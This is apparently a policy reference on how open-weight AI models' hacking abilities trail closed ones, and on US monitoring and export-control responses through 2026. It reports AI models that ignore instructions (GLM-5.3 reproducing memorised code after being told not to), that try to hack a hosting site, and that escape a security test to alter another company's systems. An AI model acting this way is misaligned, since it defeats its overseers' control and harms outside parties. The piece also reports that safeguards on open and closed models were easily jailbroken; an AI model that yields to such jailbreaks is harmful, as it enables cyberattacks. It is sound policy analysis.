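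Open-weight models have kept getting better at cyber tasks. In 2025, *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* cited tests by the nonprofit MITRE in which DeepSeek-R1 correctly answered over 90% of difficult questions about hacking. A year later, Kimi K3 could sometimes attack a small network from start to finish, which is harder than answering questions about attacks.

These quantities matter to different people. A hospital with an unpatched server should worry about the level, because an open model that can break in is a threat even if a closed model could do it faster. For defenders with access to the best closed models, the gap measures how much better their tools are than an attacker's open ones. For a government, the lag is the time it has to prepare, which is what NTIA meant by the policymaking runway.

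The lag depends on when one measures it. It is shortest on the day a new open-weight model comes out, then grows by a day every day until the next one. *How far behind are open models?* makes a related distinction between measuring a lag in hindsight and anticipating it. Its example is DeepSeek-R1, which reached the same threshold as OpenAI's o1-preview 4.3 months later. That lag can be measured exactly after DeepSeek-R1's release, but officials who needed the number when o1-preview came out could not yet measure it.

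The same article points out that the lag can look longer than it is. The first model to pass a threshold has often had a slightly lucky run, and closed models get more chances at one because testers usually test more of them than open models.

### GLM-5.3 and the tests since August 2026

When AISI published its July results, it warned that they couldn't be used to predict whether open-weight models would repeat the April jump. Some early evidence came on 14 August, when Z.ai announced GLM-5.3. The company said it would hold back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safety controls because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

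*Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026) reports that, by Z.ai's own figures, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, more than double GLM-5.2's score. Z.ai also reported a score of 84.5% on CyberGym, another test involving software flaws, against 83.8% for Anthropic's Mythos 5. Developers' figures deserve some caution. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but CAISI found the model well below Opus 4.6 on a private software test.

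Outside testers nevertheless confirmed a large improvement. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, by Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic (2026), found that GLM-5.3, like Mythos Preview, could build complete exploits without human help. *Anthropic Finds GLM-5.3 Nears Mythos Preview in Exploit Tests* (Abdullahi, 2026) described the result as near parity. Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview in April, so the lag on this skill was only about four months.

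Government testers reached conclusions similar to those of Anthropic, which sells closed models and has an interest in warning people about open ones. As Fasano and colleagues note, CAISI had already judged GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model. Japan's AI Safety Institute found the model more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

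GLM-5.3 was further behind on long attacks. The security company Irregular gave it 13 scenarios based on real incidents, in which a model has to choose a route through a simulated network and recover when something fails. It completed three at least once, according to Pogorelec's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). This was Irregular's best result for an open-weight model, but AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 trailed the leading models. Irregular had seen closed models begin a similar progression with GPT-5.2 in December 2025, about eight months before GLM-5.3.

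In AISI's tests, GLM-5.2 also lagged closed models by less on individual skills than on long attacks. Open-weight developers seem to copy individual skills faster than the ability to complete a long operation.

The newest overall estimate, from Epoch AI, is Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, which puts GLM-5.3 level with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. The apparent growth in the lag since July may partly reflect how the months are counted. Mantell and Stewart (2026), summarising the finding in *The Epoch Brief* on 23 October, counted back from that day to March or April. Counting from GLM-5.3's announcement, as AISI would, gives a lag of only four or five months.

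It is also unclear whether open-weight models lag more in hacking than in other subjects. CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 suggest they lag less. Epoch AI put the average general lag since January 2026 at four months, which suggests they lag more in hacking, unless the difference again comes from how the lags were counted.

The most concrete test involved Firefox, whose developers publish the code for a security fix before the update reaches users. An attacker can study the fix to find the flaw. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, used GLM-5.3 to do this for six Firefox releases, for about $1,000 per release. The resulting attacks needed one click. One was a website that could take files from the computer of anyone who visited it with Firefox.

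A closed model had done comparable work a few months earlier. Anthropic's *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* reports that Mythos Preview built eight working exploits from 18 recent Firefox patches. The two experiments differed too much to measure how far open models lag, but both show that the time between a public fix and its installation has become more dangerous. In 2024, GPT-4 could exploit known flaws when it had a written description of them, while GLM-5.3 could work from the fix itself.

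### How well the tests reflect real attacks

The tests probably understate what open-weight models can do. A model's score depends partly on elicitation, the search for instructions, tools and settings that bring out its full ability. AISI did not tune its setup for the open-weight models and says it likely underestimated them slightly. A determined criminal could spend weeks tuning the setup for one model.

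Token limits have a similar effect. The Decoder describes a study by Lyptus Research that measured models by how long their hardest tasks would take a human. Raising the limit from two million to ten million tokens increased GPT-5.3-Codex's result from 3.1 hours to 10.5 hours. Lyptus estimated that open models trail closed ones by 5.7 months. A low limit also understates what closed models can do, so it doesn't necessarily distort the lag. When AISI raised its limit on short tasks to 50 million tokens, each open-weight model still matched the same closed ones.

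In other ways, the tests overstate what every model can do. AISI's simulated network has no defenders or security software, and attackers face no penalty for setting off an alarm. The designers also made sure that a route to the end exists, and the attacker starts inside the network. UK AISI and CAISI therefore concluded only that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended and vulnerable business systems if someone directed it to and gave it initial access.

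That conclusion is still worrying because many small organisations fit the description. If each run has an independent 10% chance of success, someone who tries ten such networks has about a 65% chance of breaking into at least one. At a well-defended company, the failed runs might alert the security team.

Memorised code can also inflate results. In a separate test, Irregular planted flaws in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. Memorised code contributed to about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular reviewed, because a model that has memorised the original can spot what has changed. When Irregular told the model not to reproduce memorised code, it repeatedly did so anyway. Pogorelec notes that closed models also draw on memorised code, so this casts more doubt on the scores themselves than on how far open models trail closed ones.

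Safeguards are perhaps the most important difference. For the ability tests, the institutes ran the US closed models with their outer safeguards, such as filters, switched off. This is the right way to compare ability, but the public can't use the models that way. An attacker who chooses a closed model over an open-weight one faces a developer who is trying to stop them.

The open-weight models' safeguards did little to prevent misuse. GLM-5.2 refused most of CAISI's 30 openly malicious requests but none of ten exploit-building tasks. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks, and GLM-5.3 refused none of Irregular's scenarios. Fasano and colleagues got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time with simple techniques that failed against Claude, Anthropic's own model.

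For some attackers, then, the best open-weight model may be the most capable one they can use, even though it trails closed models by months. The number of such attackers depends on how well closed models' safeguards hold up outside Anthropic's tests. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that testers at Far.ai, a nonprofit, got past the safeguards of two closed models, xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. They found hundreds of jailbreaks that each work for many different requests, though the developers can still repair the safeguards.

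### Open-weight models in real attacks

There is much less evidence from real attacks than from tests. A security consultant told Axios that, in June 2026, hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how easy it was to jailbreak GLM-5.2 (*China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat*, 2026). These discussions show interest, but they don't show that anyone used the model in an attack.

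*Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims' expense* (Markovic, 2026) describes a real operation in which attackers built an AI agent that takes over AI models other people have left exposed and uses them to steal login details and mine cryptocurrency. Models that people run on their own servers are usually open-weight, so open weights probably played a part. The attackers gained free computing power as well as a model, and they might have managed with an older or weaker one.

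Nathan Lambert, who writes the AI newsletter Interconnects, argued in the autumn that fears about open weights had been exaggerated. GLM-5.3 had roughly reached the level of Mythos Preview, its weights had been public for over a month, and there was little public evidence that much had changed. After a wave of serious vulnerability disclosures that some people called "Black October", Lambert (2026) revisited the argument in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* He largely stood by it but admitted to being nervous about it.

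Lambert's original point has some force. If GLM-5.3 had made devastating attacks easy for anyone, there would probably have been clear signs of it within a month. An exploit is also only one part of an attack. Someone using the Firefox exploit would still have to get people to the website and find a way to profit from the files.

But a month is a short time for criminals to adopt a new tool, and successful intruders may stay hidden for longer than that. The October disclosures are also inconclusive, because defenders as well as attackers use AI to find flaws, and a rise in disclosures partly reflects defenders' work. Even after a confirmed attack, investigators may not be able to tell which model wrote the code, especially if the attacker ran the model privately.

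Defenders have used open-weight models in a real incident too. In July 2026, OpenAI's closed models tried to hack into the hosting site Hugging Face. Hugging Face used the open-weight model GLM-5.2 to help defend itself, according to The Next Web.

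## Has the US government done the monitoring the report asked for?

The government has done part of the monitoring. By December 2026, a government institute was testing models for hacking ability and publishing estimates of how far Chinese open-weight models trailed closed ones. NTIA had also asked for a cyber risk threshold and a list of measures to consider once a model crossed it, but no agency appears to have published either.

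### What the new administration kept

NTIA's recommendations were never legally binding, but President Trump's revocation of Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025 removed two supports for monitoring. Section 4.2 of the order had required developers of the most powerful models to give the government their safety test results. After the revocation, the government depended more on what companies agreed to share. The order had also started a hiring drive, the AI Talent Surge, which NTIA wanted to continue because officials would need technical, legal and economic specialists to interpret the evidence.

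In June 2025, the Commerce Department turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the change as a move away from regulation. The department told CAISI to sign voluntary agreements with developers and evaluate models for demonstrable risks to national security, such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. It also told CAISI to assess the AI systems of foreign rivals.

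This mandate is narrower than the monitoring NTIA wanted, which included social harms such as bias, but it still puts cyber risk near the top of the list. The instruction to study foreign systems proved useful, since the strongest open-weight models of 2026 were Chinese.

The White House set out its wider policy in *America's AI Action Plan* in July 2025. It left the decision to publish weights to developers and told agencies to create a supportive environment for open models, for instance by helping start-ups and academics get computing power. It gave NTIA the job of bringing businesses and others together to encourage small and medium-sized companies to adopt open models. This was consistent with NTIA's earlier suggestion of subsidies for open models, but the plan gave it no matching role in monitoring their risks.

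CAISI was to lead the testing of frontier models for national security risks, including cyberattacks. The White House reasoned that foreign adversaries would soon have the capabilities that made leading American models risky. NTIA's idea of a policymaking runway rests on nearly the same argument, applied to open-weight models instead of adversaries. The White House plan did not say how dangerous a model would have to be before the government acted.

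### The recommendations one by one

| What NTIA recommended in 2024 | What was visible by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Test leading closed models as an early warning | CAISI does this, with developers' cooperation |
| Decide which open-weight models to test before release, and publish the results | At least one case (Kimi K3), but no published criteria |
| Track the lag between closed and open-weight models | CAISI does this for Chinese models |
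| Keep indicators for each risk | Cyber test scores could serve, but no published list of risks |
| Set a threshold for each indicator | None published for cyber risk |
| Prepare possible responses to each risk | None published for cyber risk |
| Hire specialists and build capacity | The AI Action Plan asks for this |
| Support the benefits of open models | Kept and strengthened |

Testing closed models is real monitoring. When UK AISI and CAISI assessed Kimi K3, they could compare it with American closed models running without their outer safeguards, so the developers of those models must have cooperated.

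Closed models also gave the kind of warning NTIA hoped for, since Mythos Preview could build complete exploits about four months before GLM-5.3 could. The best-documented use of that time was by a company, Anthropic, which gave Mythos Preview to selected defenders through Project Glasswing. According to Fasano and colleagues, those defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Patching software before attackers get a comparable model is a good use of the time, but NTIA had wanted the government to be able to respond too.

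Testing no longer seems to be the slow part of monitoring. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, and CAISI completed its assessment 22 days later, on 8 July. Moonshot AI opened Kimi K3 to users on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. UK AISI and CAISI published their first results on 23 July, seven days after the model opened to users and four days before the weights were due.

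The Kimi K3 case comes close to the pre-release testing NTIA recommended, but the opportunity arose because Moonshot put the model online before publishing its weights. Another developer could publish the weights on the day it launches a model. The two institutes also had no power to make a Chinese company delay publication, whatever they found.

The Trump administration began a separate, formally voluntary safety review in 2026. It apparently excludes open-weight models, according to *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026). The exclusion seems to cover American models as well as Chinese ones. If so, the government is reviewing the closed models that give early warning but not the open-weight models the warning is about. CAISI's published tests partly fill this gap for Chinese models. The administration has disclosed so little about the review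 that outsiders can't tell what results would cause concern.

The government has kept up NTIA's recommendation to track how far open models lag behind closed ones better than any of the others. CAISI matches each new Chinese model to a closed model with a known release date, as NTIA asked, and members of Congress now use the results. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) wrote in a joint report with the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party that Chinese models can no longer be assumed to be "safely six months behind" in critical areas, particularly cybersecurity.

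That claim is right about building exploits but less clearly so about hacking in general, where Barry's estimate of the lag is still six to seven months. A government would have to decide which measure to use before acting on the lag.

Some indicators exist, though not in the organised form NTIA described. CAISI reports how many software flaws a model can exploit and how far it gets through a simulated network, and either measure could serve as an indicator of cyber risk. But NTIA also wanted officials to keep a list of risks, including unlikely ones, and to measure benefits where they mattered to a decision. It told officials to consider, among other factors, how many people and organisations use a model. The House committees found in November 2026 that American businesses already use Chinese open-weight models widely, and that much of this use is hard to track.

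### Why the missing thresholds matter

On 17 September 2026, CAISI published its finding that GLM-5.3 was the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far. Officials can learn from this ranking that the danger has grown, but not whether it has grown enough to justify a particular response. If the government had announced in 2025 that it would pay for emergency patching once an open-weight model could build complete browser exploits, officials would have known from the September result whether to start paying.

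A published threshold could show attackers which abilities officials fear most, and developers could tune models to score just below it. Officials may have thresholds they haven't published. The House committees' report has a classified annex, so at least some of the government's evidence about Chinese models is secret.

But secret thresholds lose much of the value NTIA saw in them. Developers can't plan around them, and if the government doesn't act, the public can't tell whether it judged the risk acceptable or made no judgement at all. The government could publish a fairly general threshold, such as "an open-weight model can attack a defended company network without expert help", and keep the test behind it private.

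Readiness to act is harder to assess than testing, because most of it would be invisible until officials needed it. In June 2026, the government showed that it can move quickly against closed models when it used export controls on two of Anthropic's. Anthropic could comply by switching the models off, but a developer can't switch off weights that people have downloaded. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still reduce the risks of open weights if the government applies them at the right chokepoints.

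The House committees' recommendations suggest that much of the capacity NTIA asked for was still missing more than two years later. Two of their five headings are "Know What Is Running" and "Share Threat Information and Strengthen Defenses", both of which NTIA would have counted as parts of monitoring.

### A cyber version of NTIA's template

The grid below is this reference's own illustration, adapted from NTIA's weapons example to cover hacking. No agency has adopted it, and specialists would need to correct its levels.

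The first indicator is the least skill a person needs to carry out an attack with the model's help:

- **Expert:** a professional who can write exploits without AI.
- **Practitioner:** someone with a few years of security experience.
- **Technical generalist:** someone who can program and run an AI agent but has no security training.
- **Novice:** someone who can only describe what they want.

The second indicator is the best-defended target that the model can breach at least once in repeated attempts. The levels run from a single machine with a known, unpatched flaw to an organisation with a full-time security team, such as a large bank.

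An agency could then consider these responses:

- 0: keep testing, and do nothing else.
- 1: strengthen defences, for instance by paying for faster patching or giving defenders early access to the best closed models.
- 2: require government testing of new models before anyone publishes their weights, with a short delay.
- 3: forbid the publication of weights for specific classes of new model.

| Best-defended target the model can breach | Expert | Practitioner | Technical generalist | Novice |
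|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single machine with a known, unpatched flaw | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Small network with no active defenders | 0 | 1 | **1 or 2 (GLM-5.3)** | 1 or 2 |
| Ordinary company whose staff respond to alarms | 1 | 1 or 2 | 1, 2 or 3 | 1, 2 or 3 |
| Organisation with a full-time security team | 1 or 2 | 1, 2 or 3 | 1, 2 or 3 | 1, 2 or 3 |

NTIA set the same high standard for every intervention, but this grid makes the milder measures available sooner.

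GLM-5.3 is the strongest open-weight model CAISI had tested by its September assessment. Pogorelec reports that in the three simulated attacks it completed for the security company Irregular, the model started from a foothold in one application, reached internal services and coordinated its work across several machines. It also repaired its own scripts when they failed. These results fairly clearly place it in the second row, but it failed the other ten scenarios, and its successes don't show that it could get past staff trying to stop it.

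The choice of column is a guess. GLM-5.3 worked without human help once the testers had set it up, which suggests that a technical generalist could run the same attack. Safeguards would add little to the skill required, since GLM-5.3 refused none of Irregular's tasks, and the House committees put the cost of removing them at a few thousand dollars of computing. But the people who set up the tests were professionals, and a real attacker has to get into the network first. If that takes a few years of security experience, GLM-5.3 belongs one column to the left, where the only response listed is better defences.

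So whether to require tests before release depends on how far people with different amounts of training can get with GLM-5.3, which the published tests don't measure. An agency could measure this by giving the model to groups with different amounts of training and comparing their results. It could also test the model on a simulated network with a working security team to see whether the model belongs in the third row.

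One real-world case might push the placement further down the grid. Over a few days in late September and early October 2026, someone breached several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions. The House Homeland Security Committee, citing public reports, says the attacker used an open-source penetration-testing tool developed in China and running on a DeepSeek model. Large banks normally have security teams, so if the model carried out most of the attack, the fourth row would be right for at least some open-weight models. If a skilled attacker did most of it and used the model to save time, the case belongs in the "expert" column. DeepSeek V4 Pro's poor performance in AISI's simulated network slightly favours the second reading, but a good tool can make a model much more effective than it appears in a test.

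Even if GLM-5.3 is placed correctly on the grid, its position would not show that it adds much marginal risk. The grid measures what an attacker can do with the model, regardless of what else the attacker could use. The rising baseline in NTIA's third condition therefore doesn't affect the grid, but officials can't learn from it how much they would gain by restricting one more model. It also leaves out benefits, such as the flaws that defenders find with the same model.

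The second and third responses also come too late for GLM-5.3, because its weights are already public. They could apply only to its successors, and an American rule could directly bind only developers subject to American law.

### The dispute over Chinese open-weight models

In the summer of 2026, some administration officials suggested they would soon impose export controls and other restrictions on Chinese open-weight models. According to MacCarthy, the restrictions would have been retaliation for Chinese developers' alleged distillation of American models. The proposal therefore did not result from a cyber threshold or anything like NTIA's process.

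The chipmaker Nvidia and a new group called the Little Tech Association led a campaign in defence of open models. Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter dated 24 July, begins by comparing open models to open-source software. Open-source software began in the 1980s as a challenge to the belief that companies had to keep tight control of their code, and it now supports most of the internet and many US military systems. The comparison is a reasonable guide to the benefits of letting people study and modify a technology, but it is less helpful on risk, since very little open-source software can carry out an attack by itself. Nvidia sells the chips that people use to run open models, so it has a commercial interest in their spread.

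MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, agrees that banning open models in general would be a terrible idea but thinks the campaign went too far. A model can be dangerous in ordinary use whether or not its developer publishes the weights. Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 got onto the internet during a security test and altered another company's systems. Meta plans to publish the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2, and MacCarthy sees no sense in letting Meta skip the new model's review for that reason.

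If users can easily remove an open-weight model's safeguards, reviewers should test the model without them and judge it by what it can then do. The usual objection, that reviewing safeguards is pointless when users can remove them in minutes, is a good reason to change the test in this way but not to skip it. MacCarthy answers the objection differently, arguing that people can also defeat the safeguards on closed models by fine-tuning or distillation. This answer is rather weak, because a closed model's developer can notice the attempt and close the account.

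MacCarthy also wants the government to be able to ban models that fail. Determined criminals would still find copies, but most people get weights from a site such as Hugging Face or run them on servers belonging to Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and American law can reach all of those companies. A ban would probably stop most businesses. It would do less to stop capable hackers, the main targets of a cyber restriction, because they can share files privately and rent servers abroad. MacCarthy accepts that offshore use is the real difficulty and proposes cooperation with China, with access to the American market as an incentive.

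Other critics warned that restrictions would help foreign developers. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) argues that rules penalising open-weight models at home would cede leadership in open models to other countries. The R Street Institute's *Model Panic* makes a similar argument about China and asks whether limiting access to one provider controls a capability or only determines who can use it easily. The arrival of GLM-5.3 gives some reason to doubt that such limits control a capability, though Anthropic's limits on Mythos Preview still gave defenders some extra time.

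Whether a restriction would push users towards foreign models depends on what it restricts. Stopping American companies from publishing weights would give people who wanted an open-weight model more reason to choose a Chinese one, whereas stopping Americans from using Chinese models would make them choose something else. Many American companies have already chosen Chinese models without any restriction pushing them to. The House committees attribute this to low prices and the lack of a competitive American alternative, and the first heading in their recommendations is "Build the American Alternative".

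The committees compare Chinese models to telecoms equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which American carriers bought because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. The committees think AI models will be harder to remove than the equipment, because people can adapt and rename them and build them into other products.

That comparison concerns the danger to companies that use Chinese models, which might contain hidden weaknesses or become expensive to replace. A ban on American use might reduce that danger, but it would do little about attacks by people who use those models. A criminal in another country could still use GLM-5.3 to attack American companies that had stopped using it.

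In its statement on open-weight models, Anthropic says its main worry is that authoritarian governments will use powerful AI for war and repression. It thinks this risk does not depend on whether a model's weights are public or whether American businesses use it. It suggests that the most dangerous model may be one that a developer trains in secret and gives only to the Chinese military. This is a notable concession, because Anthropic sells closed models that compete with Chinese open ones and might gain from a ban.

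NTIA's argument about foreign developers was weak in 2024 but had become much stronger by late 2026, when the most cyber-capable open-weight model came from Beijing.

The Chinese government may be in a better position to restrict these models than the US government. According to CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, Reuters had reported by late July 2026 that China's Commerce Ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to their most advanced models. One option was to bar public release. A separate CNAS piece, *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, describes draft Chinese export controls as a sign that the government might be turning away from its long support for open-weight models. If Chinese developers do keep their best models closed, the lag could grow again, whatever the US government decides.

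### What was in force by December 2026

The federal government does not appear to have adopted any general restriction on publishing or downloading open weights by early December 2026. In mid-October, it had no blanket ban on Chinese models and no comprehensive policy on distillation (Zhou, 2026, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action*). It had taken narrower measures, including bans on government purchases. In late November, the House committees were still recommending what the government should do.

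People in the industry feared that officials would put Chinese developers on the Entity List over distillation, and officials may have considered it. American companies generally need a licence to supply controlled technology to the foreign organisations on this list. Zhou found that officials had made no such listing by October. Z.ai was already on the list, but a listing limits what Americans can send to a company and does not stop them from downloading its models.

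The closest new measure is a Commerce Department rule on chips, which came into force on 19 November. It requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to Chinese companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The department's export control bureau, BIS (2026), said the rule was meant to stop companies from getting round existing limits by renting computing power in third countries. The rule could slow the training of the next Chinese open-weight model if the developer relies on rented chips abroad, but it does not cover the weights of finished models.

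A restriction on American developers would also face the constitutional problem that NTIA left for later. Vagle (2026) writes in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* that it is still unclear whether weights count as speech, and recommends building First Amendment protections into any licensing system from the start. Officials could draft such a system before they need it, which would save time if a future model crossed their chosen threshold.

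## How has the Commerce Department treated closed weights?

The Commerce Department has been stricter with closed weights than with open ones. In January 2025, six months after NTIA advised against restricting open weights, the department's export control bureau announced that companies would need a licence to send the most advanced closed weights abroad. The department dropped that rule before anyone had to comply. In June 2026, it required a licence for foreigners to use two of Anthropic's models, but withdrew the requirement 18 days later.

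Neither measure would have done much to stop the theft of weights. The January rule set security standards for weights stored abroad but not for those stored in the United States. The June directive was about who could use the models.

### A duty to report

Executive Order 14110, which commissioned the NTIA report, also told Commerce to collect information about closed weights. Under section 4.2, as printed in the Federal Register (2023), the department had 90 days to make developers of potential dual-use foundation models report:

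- their training plans, and how they protected the training process against "sophisticated threats";
- who owned and held the weights, and what physical and cybersecurity measures protected them;
- the results of safety tests, including tests of whether the model could find software flaws and write exploits.

Until Commerce set its own criteria, the duty applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. An operation is one arithmetic step, such as a multiplication, so the total roughly measures the computing used to train a model.

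Section 4.2 of the executive order set no minimum level of protection. A company that kept its weights on a poorly guarded server could comply by describing the server accurately. The reports could still have helped officials find and warn the company with the weakest protection, but the reporting requirement lost its legal basis when President Trump revoked the order.

### The January 2025 export rule

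The *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, issued by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), took effect on 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office. It mostly concerns advanced chips, but it also created a new export category, 4E091, for the weights of closed models trained with 10^26 or more operations. A company would need a licence to send such weights to any other country.

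BIS explained how to count the operations. Training a simple model that uses all its weights all the time takes about six operations per weight for each item of data, two to process the item and four to work out how to adjust the weights. A model with N weights and D items of data needs about 6ND operations. With a trillion weights and 17 trillion tokens of text, that is 6 × 10^12 × 1.7 × 10^13, or 1.02 × 10^26, which is just over the threshold.

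A developer could not easily avoid the threshold by training a small model on a large model's outputs. If more than a tenth of the training used unpublished data from a single closed model, the developer had to add the closed model's training operations to the new model's count.

The rule let companies based in 18 allied countries and territories, including Britain, Japan and Taiwan, receive the weights without a licence if they met security conditions. BIS would normally refuse applications to send the weights to anyone else.

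BIS gave offensive cyber operations as one of its reasons, alongside weapons of mass destruction, military uses and mass surveillance. Like NTIA, it noted that people with the weights can remove safeguards more easily and that copies are hard to contain. It added that such people might build agents capable of advanced cyberattacks. To assess the dangers, BIS relied mainly on intelligence assessments and the judgement of government experts.

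BIS deliberately left API access alone. People abroad could keep using the most advanced American models while the weights stayed under guard.

### How a better open model could free a closed one

BIS exempted published weights, citing NTIA's report in explaining why. BIS knew of no open-weight model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and judged the best open models weaker than the best closed ones. It concluded that the benefits of publishing weights outweighed the risks "for now", and repeated NTIA's promise to keep monitoring.

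BIS also exempted closed models less powerful than the best open-weight model. It reasoned that anyone planning to misuse AI could download the better model and would have "no incentive to divert" the weaker one. This applies marginal-risk reasoning to closed weights, using the best model already published as the baseline, as in NTIA's third condition.

To apply the exemption, an exporter would need to know how many operations it would take to match the ability of the best published model, using the most efficient published training methods. Ability would be judged by a combination of widely used benchmarks. A closed model trained with fewer operations was exempt, so the threshold was in effect 10^26 operations or this number, whichever was higher.

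Suppose a company has trained two closed models, Model A with 1.5 × 10^26 operations and Model B with 4 × 10^26.

| When | Operations needed to match the best open model | Threshold in effect | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.6 × 10^26 | 1 × 10^26 | Licence needed | Licence needed |
| A year later | 2 × 10^26 | 2 × 10^26 | Exempt | Licence needed |
| Two years later | 5 × 10^26 | 5 × 10^26 | Exempt | Exempt |

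The company doesn't change either model. Both become exempt because other developers publish better ones.

The idea is sensible, but the rule compares models by the amount of computing used to train them when it should compare their abilities. Suppose that, a year in, a developer uses secret methods to train Model C with 1.8 × 10^26 operations, and it is better than any open model. It is exempt because the threshold is by then 2 × 10^26. BIS knew that such methods existed, since it gave them as one reason why closed models were ahead. An inefficient developer might use 3 × 10^26 operations to train a model worse than the best open one and still need a licence.

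To give companies certainty, BIS also specified that the threshold could rise but not fall, even if training methods improved. If a new published method let developers match the best open model with 1.2 × 10^26 operations, the threshold would stay at 2 × 10^26, and a developer using that method could train a considerably better model and export it without a licence.

The choice of benchmarks is also a problem for cyber risk. Kimi K3 did much better on general tests than on hacking tests. If an open model like that had set the threshold, closed models that were far better at hacking could have become exempt, and a hostile intelligence service would have had a strong incentive to divert them. A separate comparison of cyber abilities would have fixed this.

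NTIA wanted evidence of substantial harm before the government restricted open weights, but BIS restricted closed weights based on a forecast that models trained with 10^26 operations would make dangerous activities much easier. According to *The Open Weight Paradox*, a post on the forum LessWrong, that threshold was about twice the computing used for the most advanced models of the time. If so, BIS was mainly restricting models that did not exist yet.

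There is a good case for acting that early, because NTIA had admitted that evidence about a model might arrive only after its release. The restriction was also fairly mild for developers, who could still sell API access to their models anywhere.

### Security for weights stored abroad

The rule's security conditions were much more specific than anything in the executive order. Data centres had to meet the standards for FedRAMP High, the US government's strictest security level for commercial cloud services, and an outside assessor had to certify this every year. Server rooms could not have windows, and the site needed either guards patrolling around the clock or an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response time. Operators also had to vet staff and exclude anyone who had worked for the government, military or intelligence services of China or other countries of concern.

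Some conditions dealt specifically with weights. Operators had to keep them on machines that no other organisation used and limit how fast data could leave through any connection to them. If a connection was fast enough for someone to extract the weights within six months, the operator could offer access only through a narrow, carefully reviewed API.

For example, a trillion weights stored at two bytes each take up two terabytes. To steal them in six months, or about 15.8 million seconds, a thief would need to extract about 127 kilobytes per second. An ordinary home internet connection is faster than that, so almost any general-purpose connection to the weights would have been too fast to prevent the theft. An API that returns only text can be much slower than 127 kilobytes per second and still be useful.

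These conditions would have made weights harder to steal from a data centre in a country such as India. But a company that kept its weights in California needed no export licence and did not have to meet them. This gap was large, but it came from the limits of export law.

### What happened to the rule

Most of the rule would have become binding on 15 May 2025, and the security conditions for storing weights would have followed in January 2026. On 13 May 2025, Commerce "initiated a rescission" of the rule, according to the law firm Akin (2025). Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025) reports that BIS told its officials not to enforce the rule, promised a replacement, and said it would formalise the rescission in the Federal Register.

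It is unclear whether BIS ever formally repealed the rule. Thirteen months later, Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) described the rule as subject to a non-enforcement policy, which suggests that BIS had not yet repealed it. The control on closed weights has never operated in practice.

### The directive of June 2026

On 12 June 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an "is-informed letter", which is a notice that a particular company needs a licence for particular exports. The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before giving access to its two most capable models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, to any foreign person anywhere in the world, including its own foreign employees in the United States. The January 2025 rule had specifically exempted such employees.

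The stated concern was cyber risk. According to Mayer Brown, a US company had told senior officials that researchers could bypass the models' safeguards and access their full hacking abilities, including finding unknown flaws and writing working exploits. Lutnick warned in his letter that military intelligence officials in countries such as China and Russia could exploit the models, according to a Reuters account cited in *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse* (Kim, 2026).

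The licence requirement applied to foreigners, but Anthropic switched both models off for everyone worldwide, including Americans, because, as Khawam explains, it could not check each user's nationality in real time. An email address or payment card does not show whether someone is a US citizen, and a foreign user can connect from inside the United States.

On 26 June, Lutnick exempted certain "trusted partners" and Anthropic's foreign staff from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, and Anthropic began supplying that model to American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. Fable 5 remained unavailable. Four days later, Lutnick wrote that a licence was "no longer required" for either model, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic restored access on 1 July.

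Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) noted that the government did not publish the original order. The public therefore first learned of it from Anthropic, and other developers had no published standard for judging whether their own models might face a similar order. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could identify the technical features that concern it and list them in a temporary export category, which would give developers something close to the thresholds NTIA recommended.

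### Is using a hosted model an export?

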